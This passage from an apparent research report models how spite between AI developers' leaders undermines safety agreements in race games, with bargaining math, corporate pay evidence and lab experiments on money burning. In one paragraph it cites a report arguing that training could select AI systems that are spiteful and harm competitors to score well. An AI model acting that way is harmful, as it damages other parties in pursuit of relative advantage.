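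Betrayal lowers the betrayer's payoff by 1 unit (from 4 to 3) and the rival's by 4. A developer therefore prefers to betray when σ, the amount it would give up to take one unit from its rival, is more than a quarter of a unit. In any stag hunt, the threshold is the betrayer's loss divided by the victim's loss, so agreements are most fragile when the betrayer loses little compared with the victim.

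Spite makes a safety agreement harder to reach well before it reaches the threshold. In this example, a selfish developer will be careful if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will be. At σ = 0.1 it needs to be at least 78% sure, and at σ = 0.2 at least 92%.

The same method works for both models of the AI race. Spite multiplies the attraction of getting ahead by 1 + σ, because the rival's loss now counts as a gain. It multiplies the shared danger by 1 − σ, because the rival's harm offsets part of one's own. With a σ of 0.5, joint caution is therefore stable only if the danger, relative to the advantage of haste, is three times as large as it would need to be without spite. With a σ of 0.8, it must be nine times as large.

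In RAND's model with a shared cost of 2, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma once spite (σ) exceeds 0.25. In Ikaxas's model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability of doom needed for a stag hunt is 10% without spite, 25% at σ = 0.5 and 50% at σ = 0.8. Ikaxas notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have each put the probability at 10% or more. Such a probability could make joint caution stable between selfish leaders, but might not be high enough if they are moderately spiteful.

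Ikaxas also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, since a developer deciding whether to betray a paused rival would not be the one losing. With spite, the threshold does depend on this, because a hostile developer enjoys inflicting a loss more when the loss is worse.

Political scientists have argued about the same effect among states. Snidal found that a concern for relative gains matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two players. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments, and Snidal replies with a further proof that the effect of the number of players does not depend on those assumptions.

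If a developer subtracts σ times the *average* payoff of its rivals from its own, a deal with one rival is worth more to it when there are more developers in the industry. Suppose a deal between two developers gives each of them 1 and does not affect anyone else. With σ = 1 and no other developers, the deal is worth nothing to either. With three others in the industry, it is worth 0.75 to each, because each also gains ground on those left out. But if a chief executive resents one particular rival, a deal with that rival is still worth nothing, however many other companies there are.

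### Agreements backed by retaliation

Even when spite has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would welcome an agreement enforced by a third party, because each still prefers joint caution to joint haste. At σ = 0.5, each values joint caution at 2 and joint haste at 1. Without a third party, they may be able to enforce the agreement themselves by threatening to retaliate.

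Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, that developer gets 5 and the careful one gets 0. Each promises to be careful until the other is hasty, and then to be hasty in every later round.

Whether the promise holds depends on the *discount factor*, δ (delta), which is how much a unit of payoff in the next round is worth now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth 0.81. The factor is below 1 partly because people are impatient and partly because there may not be another round.

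- Being careful forever is worth 3(1 − σ) per round, or 3(1 − σ)/(1 − δ) in total.
- Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 − σ in every later round, or 5 + δ(1 − σ)/(1 − δ) in total.

Being careful is at least as good when

δ ≥ (2 + 3σ) / (4 + σ)

A selfish developer needs a discount factor of at least 0.50 to keep a safety agreement. The minimum rises to 0.78 at σ = 0.5 and to 1 at σ = 1, where the developer would have to value the distant future as much as the present. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives the general version of this rule for sellers who fix prices. The minimum discount factor is the extra profit from cheating divided by the difference between the profit from cheating and the profit under punishment.

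Spite makes cheating more tempting and weakens the punishment for it. At σ = 0.5, the immediate temptation to cheat rises from 2 to 3.5, because the developer also values its rival's loss. The punishment falls from 2 per round to 1, because it hurts the rival too, and at σ = 1 it falls to zero. No harsher punishment is possible, since a developer can always secure the value of joint haste by being hasty itself.

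This kind of agreement is hard to sustain in a race to AGI, because at some point there is no next round. Abraham and colleagues include this in a second version of their model, where somebody may succeed in any round. Suppose a leader's patience alone would give a δ of 0.95, but there is a 20% chance per round that the race ends. The effective δ is then 0.76, which is more than enough for a selfish leader but slightly too low for one with σ = 0.5. As AGI gets closer, δ falls further, so an agreement between hostile developers may break down earlier than the same agreement between selfish ones.

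Quick detection makes cooperation much easier to sustain, because a "round" is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose a payoff a year from now is worth 0.6 today. If cheating takes a year to discover, cooperation fails once σ is above about 0.17. If it takes a month, the monthly discount factor is about 0.96, and cooperation can continue even with σ at almost 0.9.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study the extreme case in which two firms see each other's progress and can respond at once. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria, and at high risk, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. When racing is a credible threat, the firms can keep to the safe pace permanently if and only if both would profit more from doing so than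 from racing together.

If firms respond to each other instantly, spite below 1 should not change that condition. A firm that speeds up only gets a joint race, and spite reduces the value of the joint race and the joint slow pace in the same proportion. Spite becomes a problem when progress is hidden, because a hostile firm can then enjoy being ahead for a while as its rival loses money.

### Bargaining over the terms

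So far we have assumed that the benefits of an agreement are equal and fixed. In practice, the parties have to settle who slows down by how much, who pays for testing and who gets the credit. Suppose an outside body will enforce any agreement two developers reach. An agreement gives them a total benefit of 1 to divide, and without one each gets *d*, which is less than a half.

If developer A gets a share *x*, its rival gets 1 − x. A values this at x − σ(1 − x) and values having no agreement at d − σd. It accepts if the first is at least as large as the second, which means that its share must be at least

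[σ + d(1 − σ)] / (1 + σ)

If the rival has the same σ, it insists on the same minimum. Subtracting both minimums from 1 leaves a range of acceptable splits with a width of

(1 − σ)(1 − 2d) / (1 + σ)

With d = 0.2, two selfish developers would both accept any split that gives each of them between 0.2 and 0.8, a range of 0.6. At σ = 0.5 each insists on at least 0.4, so the range shrinks to 0.2. At σ = 0.8 the range is less than 0.07. At σ = 1 both accept only an exactly equal split, and they are indifferent between that split and no agreement.

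As long as σ is below 1, there is some split that both developers prefer to no agreement. But they may not be able to adjust the terms of a real safety agreement finely enough to reach it. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, might set back the company in front much more than the one behind. If the only workable rule splits the gain 65 to 35, two selfish developers will sign it, but the one getting 35 will refuse if its σ is above a third.

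People also argue about how to measure the shares. If the range is 0.6, two companies can have quite different estimates of what a rule would cost them and still both accept it, but if the range is only 0.07, a small disagreement about the value of a delayed product is enough to end the talks.

### How much an agreement on full safety is worth

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model can be used to calculate what hostile developers would gain from an agreement. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, μ = 1, and they could make a binding agreement to take every precaution. A disaster is again worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

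- With the agreement there is no disaster, and each team wins half the time. Each expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e), which is 1 − e/2.
- Without it, each chooses a safety level of 1/(2e), as long as *e* is at least 0.5. The result is the same as before but only happens with that probability, so each expects (1 − e/2)/(2e), which is 1/(2e) − 1/4.

The gain from agreeing is the difference between the two:

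1.25 − (e + 1/e)/2

At e = 0.5 the gain from the agreement is zero, because the teams take full precautions anyway. The gain rises to 0.25 at e = 1, falls to 0.17 at e = 1.5 and is zero again at e = 2. When e = 2, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, so an even chance of winning or losing is worth the same as a disaster. Above 2, both teams would turn down the agreement.

An agreement is therefore most valuable to developers with a middling level of enmity. In a winner-take-all race, selfish developers have *e* = 1, so any spite reduces their gain from an agreement. If the loser would keep half of what the winner gets, selfish developers have *e* = 0.5 and don't need an agreement. Adding spite of σ = 0.5 raises their *e* to 1, which creates the danger and maximizes the value of an agreement.

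A team that wants an agreement may still gain by breaking it. If one team secretly cuts its precautions while the other takes all of them, the most it can gain is about 0.04 at e = 1, by choosing a safety level of 0.82, and about 0.16 at e = 1.5, by choosing 0.67. As enmity rises from e = 1 to e = 1.5, the benefit of the agreement falls by a third and the gain from cheating more than triples.

### Disasters that hit both sides equally

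A developer with σ = 1 is the hardest case. It is indifferent between shared ruin and shared prosperity, so warnings about a shared disaster give it no reason to be careful. A developer with σ = 0.9 counts a loss of 100 on each side as a loss of 10.

A spiteful leader might welcome a disaster that would hurt the rival more. Suppose company A loses 10 from a public scandal about AI and company B loses 15. If the head of A has σ = 0.8, the scandal is worth −10 + (0.8 × 15) = 2 to them.

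One reply is that a leader can outrank a rival only while both are alive, because people compare their wealth, fame and market share with those of other living people. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state cannot outlast humanity, so a threat to humanity's existence is also a threat to national survival.

A difference-maximiser may still not be careful. Suppose a leader values winning at 1, losing at −1, and death at 0 because it ends the comparison. Death is then better than losing, and an even chance of winning or losing is worth the same as death. This is the case of e = 2, in which an agreement on full safety is worth nothing.

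For the reply to work, the leader must also value being alive for its own sake. If being alive is worth *v*, then winning is worth v + 1 and losing is worth v − 1, while death is still worth 0. Rescaling so that winning is worth 1 gives

e = 2 / (v + 1)

Once *v* is above 1, the leader would rather lose than die. At *v* = 3, enmity falls to 0.5, and in the race without information both teams take full precautions even without an agreement. Most people presumably value their lives far more highly than that, so leaders who believe haste could kill everyone should be willing to agree even when their rivalry is fairly extreme.

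This assumes that the leader's spite covers only the rival's winnings and not the rival's survival. Adding spite to the formulas of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two evenly matched parties gives the following thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before joint restraint is stable:

| Spite weight (σ) | Spite about winnings only | Spite about everything |
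|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 4.2 | never |

In the middle column, restraint is always worthwhile if the catastrophe is bad enough, but the pure difference-maximiser in the last column races however bad it is. A chief executive would fit the last column only if they regarded a rival's death as full compensation for their own.

The reply doesn't apply to disasters that people survive. If an accident leads governments to ban both companies' products for a year, the two leaders can still compare themselves with each other, and a leader with σ = 0.8 minds the shared loss only a fifth as much as a selfish one would. The reply also doesn't apply to a leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible.

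Wanting to stay alive can also be a reason to hurry. A reader of Ikaxas's essay commented that, for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could decide whether they die of old age or live for a very long time. An elderly leader who believed this might think delay more dangerous than haste, with or without a rival.

### One spiteful developer, or none

In the stag hunt above, as with Han and colleagues' payoffs, one spiteful developer is enough to prevent joint caution. If B has σ = 0.5 and A is selfish, both are hasty and each gets 2 instead of 4. Reassuring A doesn't help because A is right to expect B to be hasty.

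An agreement enforced by the threat of retaliation can tolerate somewhat more spite. Each developer's decision to cheat depends only on its own σ, so in the repeated game A needs a discount factor of at least 0.50 and B needs at least 0.78. The agreement holds if both are patient enough, which is a stricter requirement for B.

When the two bargain over terms that someone else will enforce, B's spite can win it a larger share. With d = 0.2, B insists on a share of at least 0.4 and A on only 0.2, so B's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. If they settle in the middle, B gets 0.6, whereas two selfish developers would get 0.5 each. A purely selfish leader therefore has a reason to act as if they hated their rival, which makes it harder for others to tell who is really spiteful.

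Falsely believing that a rival is spiteful can be as harmful as actual spite. Suppose A and B are both selfish, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is spiteful enough to be hasty. Each then expects a payoff of 2.4 from being careful (0.6 × 4) and 2.6 from being hasty (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2). Both are therefore hasty, and each takes the other's haste as a sign that its suspicion was right.

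In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when each expects the other to. Askell and colleagues applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), arguing that companies that distrust each other have less reason to expect cooperation in return. They point out that any solution to a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Two companies that are unsure whether their rival is spiteful could therefore design an agreement that would hold even if the rival were spiteful.

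Underestimating a rival's spite is also a mistake, but the harm comes in bargaining. If A thinks B is selfish, it might offer B a share of 0.3 and expect B to accept. If B is actually spiteful, with σ = 0.5, it will refuse, although both would have accepted a share of 0.5. If A instead mistakes a selfish B for a spiteful one, it will offer 0.4 or more and get an agreement on slightly worse terms. So a leader may do well to seem spiteful when bargaining over enforceable terms and trustworthy when an agreement depends on trust, but it would be hard to keep up both impressions with the same rival.

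## Why would competition leave spiteful or status-driven leaders in charge?

A chief executive who gives up profit to hurt a rival ought to lose ground to competitors who don't, and then lose the job. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman made the general argument in the early 1950s. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) summarises their view that economists can assume firms maximise profit because more profitable rivals drive out those that don't. If they are right, race models with a positive spite weight (σ) describe leaders who won't last long.

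The argument that competition removes such leaders is fairly convincing when each firm is too small to affect the others. When there are only a few firms, a leader's known desire to beat a rival can change how the rival behaves, and the firm may gain more from that change than it loses from the desire itself.

### Two firms deciding how much to produce

Suppose two firms make the same product at the same cost, and the price falls as they produce more. Let A be the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of making one unit, and measure output so that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is

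q₁ × (A − q₁ − q₂)

Firm 1 maximises this by producing (A − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces A/3 and earns A²/9.

Suppose firm 2's chief executive has σ = 1 and maximises the difference between the two profits, which is (q₂ − q₁)(A − q₁ − q₂). The best choice is q₂ = A/2, whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1's most profitable response is to produce A/4. Firm 2 then earns A²/8, which is more than the A²/9 it would earn if both firms maximised their own profit, and firm 1 earns A²/16. If both chief executives maximise the difference, each firm produces A/2, the price falls to cost and neither firm makes a profit.

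With A = 12, the results are:

| Who maximises the difference? | Outputs (firm 1, firm 2) | Profit per unit | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| Only firm 2 | 3, 6 | 3 | 9, 18 |
| Both | 6, 6 | 0 | 0, 0 |

A profit-maximiser in charge of firm 2 could threaten to produce 6, but firm 1 would have no reason to believe it. A leader who wants firm 1 to do badly would carry out the threat, so firm 1 produces less. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 gave the example of openly handing authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows.

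Heifetz and colleagues separate the direct effect of such a bias, through the player's own actions, from its indirect effect, through the opponent's response. When the bias is small, the direct loss is negligible. If firm 2 produces 4.1 instead of 4 and firm 1 doesn't react, firm 2 loses only 0.01. If firm 1 expects this and cuts its output to 3.95, firm 2 gains about 0.2.

### Owners who hire a fighter

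Owners can exploit this effect without disliking anyone. In the 1980s, as Ritz recounts, Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas showed that owners who want only profit may earn more by rewarding their managers for something else, such as sales. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999) consider two firms in a market like the one above, where one owner can tie a manager's pay to relative profit. They prove that this owner will always do so to some extent, even if demand and costs are not linear.

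Suppose both owners can choose between a profit-maximising manager and a spiteful one with σ = 1/3, and that A = 12. If the rival firm has a profit-maximiser, a spiteful manager earns the firm 17.3 and a profit-maximiser earns it 16. If the rival has a spiteful manager, the figures are 13.5 and 13.0. The owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hire spiteful managers and earn 13.5 each, although both would earn 16 with profit-maximisers.

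Ritz found contracts of roughly this kind in 2004 company filings. General Motors, Ford and Morgan Stanley all based executives' pay partly on market share, though none of the firms Ritz examined used relative profit. League tables rank investment banks by market share, and some banks reportedly took on work at a loss to climb them.

In Ritz's model, a manager's personal bias can substitute for a contract, so an owner who wants an aggressive manager could hire someone who already cares about being number one. Concern for status might even help a candidate get hired.

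### Surviving by hurting others more

Spite can help a firm survive even when its rivals do not react. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that a firm with market power may harm its competitors more than itself. In the example above, suppose firm 2 raises its output to 6 while firm 1 stays at 4. Firm 2's profit falls from 16 to 12, but firm 1's falls from 16 to 8. Firm 2 is now more likely to survive than firm 1, though less likely than if it had maximised its profit.

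Whether this keeps a spiteful leader in charge depends on how competition eliminates firms. If investors abandon whichever firm is behind, firm 2 survives, but if any firm earning less than 13 goes bankrupt, both fail.

Koçkesen and colleagues looked for general conditions under which players who care about relative as well as absolute payoffs earn more than those who care only about their own. Their results for two otherwise identical players depend on how each responds to the other:

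- If the best response to a more aggressive opponent is to be more aggressive too, the player who cares about relative payoffs never earns less than the other.
- If the best response is to back off, this player still has the advantage under some further conditions. The main one is that two selfish players would have no equilibrium in which they behave differently from each other.

The game of chicken, which Koçkesen and colleagues call hawk-dove, fails the last condition. In their example, two players who both stand firm get 1 each. If only one yields, that player gets 5 and the other gets 15. Someone with a moderate concern for relative payoffs may still yield to an opponent who stands firm, because 5 is much better than 1. Hehenkamp's *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* extends the theory to other games and applies it to two-player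 contests for a prize.

Similar reasoning may apply to AI systems. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a Center on Long-Term Risk report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, argues that training could select for spite in two ways. Other agents may give in to a system they expect to accept large losses in a conflict, and harming competitors may help a system get the highest score. The report suggests selecting systems on absolute rather than relative performance.

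### The same behaviour in a race

In the quantity game, spite benefits customers because total output rises from 8 to 9 if one leader is spiteful and to 12 if both are. In a race, a spiteful developer competes by taking fewer precautions, which increases a risk that everyone shares. For example, in Armstrong and colleagues' winner-take-all race with no information and μ = 1, a single developer with σ = 0.5 raises the risk of disaster from 0.50 to 0.58.

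Spite also leaves a developer worse off in this race, at least in absolute terms. (The rest of the race figures here are new calculations from the same model.) If winning safely counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two selfish developers can expect 0.25 each. If one has σ = 0.5, it can expect 0.22 and its selfish rival 0.20. The spiteful developer does better than its rival but worse than if it had been selfish, partly because the rival responds by taking fewer precautions too.

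Heifetz and colleagues give a rule that explains the difference. When each player's aggression hurts the other, a player benefits from a bias towards aggression if the opponent responds by backing off, and from a bias towards restraint if the opponent responds in kind. Suppose one developer in the race is known to insist on a safety level of 0.55. Its selfish rival then does best by raising its own level from 0.50 to 0.53. The careful developer's expected payoff rises slightly to 0.26, and the risk of disaster falls from 0.50 to 0.46. On this model, shareholders looking for a strategic advantage should want a chief executive with a reputation for caution.

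In the model, the spiteful developer is more likely than its rival to win the race. If money and staff flow to whoever seems likely to win, competition may favour spiteful leaders even though they reduce their own firm's expected payoff. A disaster would come too late to correct this, because in the model it happens only after someone has won.

### What if the rival can't tell?

Spite works as a commitment only if the rival knows about it. Firm 1 produces 4 units if it believes that firm 2 maximises profit. A leader of firm 2 who secretly maximises the difference between the two firms' profits still produces 6 units, and the firm earns 12, a quarter less than it would under a profit-maximising leader.

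Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, find that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, evolution can settle only on outcomes that would also be equilibria between selfish players. More surprisingly, making preferences visible does not help spite survive either. When everyone can see them and any preference can arise, a stable outcome must be efficient for the players, which rules out two firms driving down each other's profits.

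This conflicts with earlier models in which spite is stable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, describes one whose formula gives a stable spite weight of 1/3 in the quantity game. The results differ because Dekel and colleagues allow newcomers that behave like everyone else towards the spiteful majority but cooperate with each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that this strategy is complex and that complexity carries a penalty.

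The effort of learning a strategy can also eliminate spite, though. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that in a single game, learning one fixed action takes the least effort, and the stable result is the same as between selfish players. Spite returns in their simulations when players face many different games and learning a separate rule for each takes a lot of effort. Running a company seems closer to playing many games, so a general urge to beat a rival could survive as a rule of thumb even if it sometimes loses money.

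There is a similar dispute about managers' contracts. According to Ritz, Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a contract has no value as a commitment if rivals can't see it or the parties can renegotiate it. Kyle Bagwell then showed that even a tiny chance that rivals misread an action could destroy the value of committing to it. Later theory and experiments have weakened both objections. In one experiment, Bagwell's result held for inexperienced players when errors were common, but failed for experienced players. Ritz still considers it crucial that the parties cannot renegotiate.

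A personal grudge may work better than a contract because rivals can see it when a chief executive insults them in public, and a board can't renegotiate someone's feelings. But insults are easy to make, and a selfish leader may fake hostility to get better terms. A history of fights that hurt the leader's own interests should be more convincing.

### Paying managers to beat their peers

A company can also give its chief executive a positive σ through *relative performance pay*, a bonus that depends on how the firm does compared with a group of peers. Companies usually use it to avoid rewarding or punishing managers for luck that affects a whole industry, such as a recession. But a manager can also earn the bonus by making the peers do worse.

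Martin and Timmermans (2025), in *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation*, report that more than half of large listed US firms explicitly tie executive pay to how the firm performs against its peers. They give the example of JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive would receive shares worth about $36.75 million if the bank outperformed all its peers over three years, and nothing if all of them outperformed it.

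Relative pay plans seem to go with more aggressive competition. According to Strategic Finance's *The effect of relative performance evaluations*, a study of the largest US companies from 2006 to 2017 used news headlines to count competitive actions such as price cuts, new products and lawsuits. Among companies with relative pay, the study looked at how much peer groups overlapped, meaning that firms named each other as peers. Companies with the most overlap took about 36% more competitive actions than those with none, and had lower operating margins.

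Martin and Timmermans found that managers whose bonuses depended on how their firm's accounting results, such as profits, compared with other firms' issued about 24% fewer earnings forecasts than managers without such bonuses. They attribute this to forecasts helping competitors invest well. By the same reasoning, a chief executive with this kind of bonus would have a financial motive to keep a useful safety technique secret. The pattern did not hold for bonuses based on relative share prices, perhaps because forecasts can also raise a firm's own share price. These are correlations, and firms that choose relative pay may differ in other ways.

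Older evidence on executives' pay is mixed. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, found that chief executives were more likely to get a raise and keep their jobs when their firm did well, and less likely when the industry or the stock market did well. The comparison with the whole market seemed to matter more than the comparison with the industry, and hurting one rival barely changes how a firm compares with the whole market.

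By contrast, *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 1999) found that executives' pay rose when rival firms did well, especially in more competitive industries. That amounts to a negative σ. The paper argues that owners want to soften competition, which makes sense if rivals would match every price cut.

In principle, owners could choose whichever sign of the spite weight suits them. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, study contracts that reward managers for a combination of their own firm's profit and its rival's, as in the spite-weight formula. If owners have enough control over managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the managers compete on price or on quantity.

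### Boards, shared investors and founders

Boards seem to worry about managers who would hurt their own firm to hurt a rival. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, compared firms in cartels, which secretly agree not to compete hard, with other firms. Cartel members were about 60% more likely to use relative pay, which rewards managers for outperforming rivals, and often dropped it when the authorities broke up the cartel. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that boards like relative pay but avoid it when managers are free to start a price war. A binding safety agreement might have a similar effect, since a leader who can't cut precautions has to pursue the rivalry in some less dangerous way.

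Investors who own shares in both firms have more reason to object to spite. In the quantity game, a spiteful chief executive raises firm 2's profit by 2 and lowers firm 1's by 7. An investor with equal stakes in the two firms loses overall, and an investor gains only if their stake in firm 1 is less than two sevenths of their stake in firm 2. In a race, even an investor who owns shares in only one developer could lose, because a disaster could also destroy the rest of their portfolio.

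Both checks work only if someone can overrule the chief executive. A founder with most of the votes can ignore other shareholders and replace directors who object. The founder may also hold most of their wealth in one company, and so lack a diversified investor's reason for restraint. If each person's σ is weighted by their influence, the firm will act with a σ close to the founder's.

Founder control also makes spite more effective as a commitment, because rivals cannot hope that the board will eventually step in, as they could with a hired manager. This could make the founder's company more profitable in a market where rivals back off, but in a race where they respond in kind, it gives them more reason to cut their own precautions.

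A founder with a large stake pays for spite in a way that a salaried manager does not. If a feud costs the company $1 billion, a founder with a 40% stake loses $400 million. But a founder who already has more money than they can spend may not miss it much, and may care much more about who wins.

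## How often do people pay to harm others in experiments?

A race model can take any spite weight (σ) as an input, so it matters which values are realistic. Economists have looked for spite by letting people pay to reduce a stranger's earnings. Someone who pays 25 cents to destroy a dollar of another person's money, with no other motive, has a σ of at least 0.25. Across these experiments, people pay to reduce the other person's earnings about 30% of the time. Far fewer seem to do it out of spite alone, because many think the other person doesn't deserve the money or expect their own earnings to be reduced.

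### Burning money that others don't deserve

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, into groups of four. Everyone first won money by betting. The two members whose surnames came first in the alphabet also got larger stakes and a gift, so they had about £11 on average, compared with about £6 for the other two. Each person could then anonymously "burn" the others' money. Burning £1 of someone else's money cost the burner between 2p and 25p, depending on the session.

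Nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, but 62.5% of players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Some players may have misunderstood the game, but 58% burned money even among those who seemed to understand it and had heard an extra spoken explanation.

The price had no detectable effect on how many people burned. It did seem to affect how much they burned, which averaged about £5.60 at prices up to 10p and £3.15 at 25p. This is awkward for a fixed σ, since somebody with σ = 0.1 should burn at 5p and stop at 25p. A formula that Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, use to organise this literature suggests an explanation. Leaving out its terms for inequality and retaliation, someone who destroys money gets

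value = own payoff + α + β × damage

Here β serves as the spite weight, and α is the satisfaction from doing any harm, however small. People with a large α will want to destroy something at almost any price, but they have a reason to destroy less when the price is higher.

Much of the burning was probably a response to unfairness. The two disadvantaged players burned about a pound for every pound others had received as gifts, but much less for every pound others had won by betting. The advantaged players didn't follow this pattern, and Zizzo and Oswald think many of them were retaliating in advance. One wrote of the other players, "So I fried them first (1000 each!)".

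People also targeted the rich in other experiments. Zizzo reports in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000) that 80% of those who burned or redistributed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones. In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), people paid to change others' incomes even though there was no cooperation to encourage, and inequality strongly influenced how often they did so and by how much. A chief executive with similar motives might resent a rival's lucky break but not success the rival had earned.

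### Destruction that nobody can trace

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the *joy-of-destruction game*, which gives both players the same expected earnings to remove unfairness as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. Each student kept the same anonymous partner throughout and, after each round, could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings at no cost to themselves.

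In the open version, where players could see exactly what their partner had done, 8.5% of decisions were destructive. The share was 39.4% in the hidden version, where each player also suffered a random loss of up to €1.60, so a victim usually couldn't tell whether the partner was to blame. Students with low earnings did not destroy more than others, which counts against envy as the explanation.

Destruction rose sharply in the final round of both versions, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, not kindness, had kept destruction low in the open version. With only 20 pairs, the exact percentages are not very reliable. Because destruction was free, the game shows only that some people have a σ above zero.

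In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), people could pay to destroy another player's money, and they played only once, which ruled out later retaliation. Destroying five units cost one unit, so someone acting purely out of spite needed a σ of at least 0.2. According to Jeon and Mago, 25.8% destroyed money when chance might also have destroyed it, and 10% did when the victim would know who was responsible. Apparently some people want to harm others but don't want to seem spiteful, to others or to themselves.

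The hidden version of the experiment is probably the better guide to how companies behave. A chief executive who wants to withhold a safety technique from a rival can usually cite legal advice, security or a lack of time, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that the real motive was different.

### Attacking out of fear

Two players who can hurt each other may both attack out of fear, without either being spiteful. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56% of those who destroyed money in the hidden version expected the other player to do the same, as did 86% in the open version. Some may have said this to justify themselves, but experiments that remove the danger suggest that much of the fear is real.

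Jeon and Mago describe a game by Simunovic and colleagues in which about half of the participants struck first when either side could strike, but only 4% did when the other player was defenceless. When players could buy a defence instead, most of those who had chosen to strike preferred the defence. In a longer game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out the partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to respond. The destruction rate was 78% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Most attacks came in the first round, and pairs with no attack in that round attacked much less afterwards.

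Some people do act spitefully in other one-sided games. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of people destroyed the money of a stranger who could not harm them, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% did so when destruction was free. So pure spite towards a stranger seems to motivate between almost nobody and about one person in six.

If fear causes most of the aggression, that is fairly good news for safety agreements. Two companies may not need to like each other, and making each less vulnerable to the other's cheating could be enough. The first few months of an agreement would then be the most dangerous.

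### Punishing people who cooperate

Agreements need penalties, which people can use spitefully. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each round, the four members of a group received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens, but any individual earned more by keeping their own tokens.

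Members then saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from someone. They mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. But some punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, people punished generous members as harshly as stingy ones.

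Over ten rounds in fixed groups, cooperation was lower in cities with more antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Punishing low contributors also did less to raise their contributions in cities where generous members could expect to be punished too.

Some of this was revenge. People who had just been punished were more likely to punish high contributors, probably because they guessed that high contributors had punished them. The pattern was clear in only about half of the cities. In this report's terms, revenge is negative reciprocity rather than spite, but it affects an agreement in much the same way. A company fined for cutting corners might retaliate against whichever competitor had pushed hardest for the rules.

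Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak rule of law and norms of civic cooperation. The students had similar backgrounds everywhere, so the differences between countries are hard to attribute to age or class. These differences suggest that no single value of σ fits everyone in a race model, and that how people use penalties depends partly on whether they accept the rules behind them.

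### Herders, committees and entrepreneurs

Students playing for small sums may not be typical. In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran the joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. They compared two areas whose people have similar political, cultural and social backgrounds, but where geology causes a lasting difference in how much grass grows.

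Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders in the poorer area paid to destroy another herder's money, compared with 23% in the richer one. Fear of being attacked explained part of the difference. Among those who expected an attack, 93% in the poorer area destroyed money themselves, compared with 69% in the richer area. But among those who did not expect one, 22% in the poorer area and 7% in the richer area still did so, so scarcity seems to go with more spite as well. Years of competing for the same grass may teach people that a neighbour's gain is their own loss. AI leaders competing for the same customers, chips and researchers could learn something similar, though nobody has tested this.

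Vorlaufer's experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia, which Jeon and Mago also describe, helps answer another objection, that people destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. If so, they should do it more when they have to tell the experimenter what they chose. But the rate was lowest in that condition, at 16%, compared with 19% when nobody could identify them and 30% when the experimenter could but the other participants could not.

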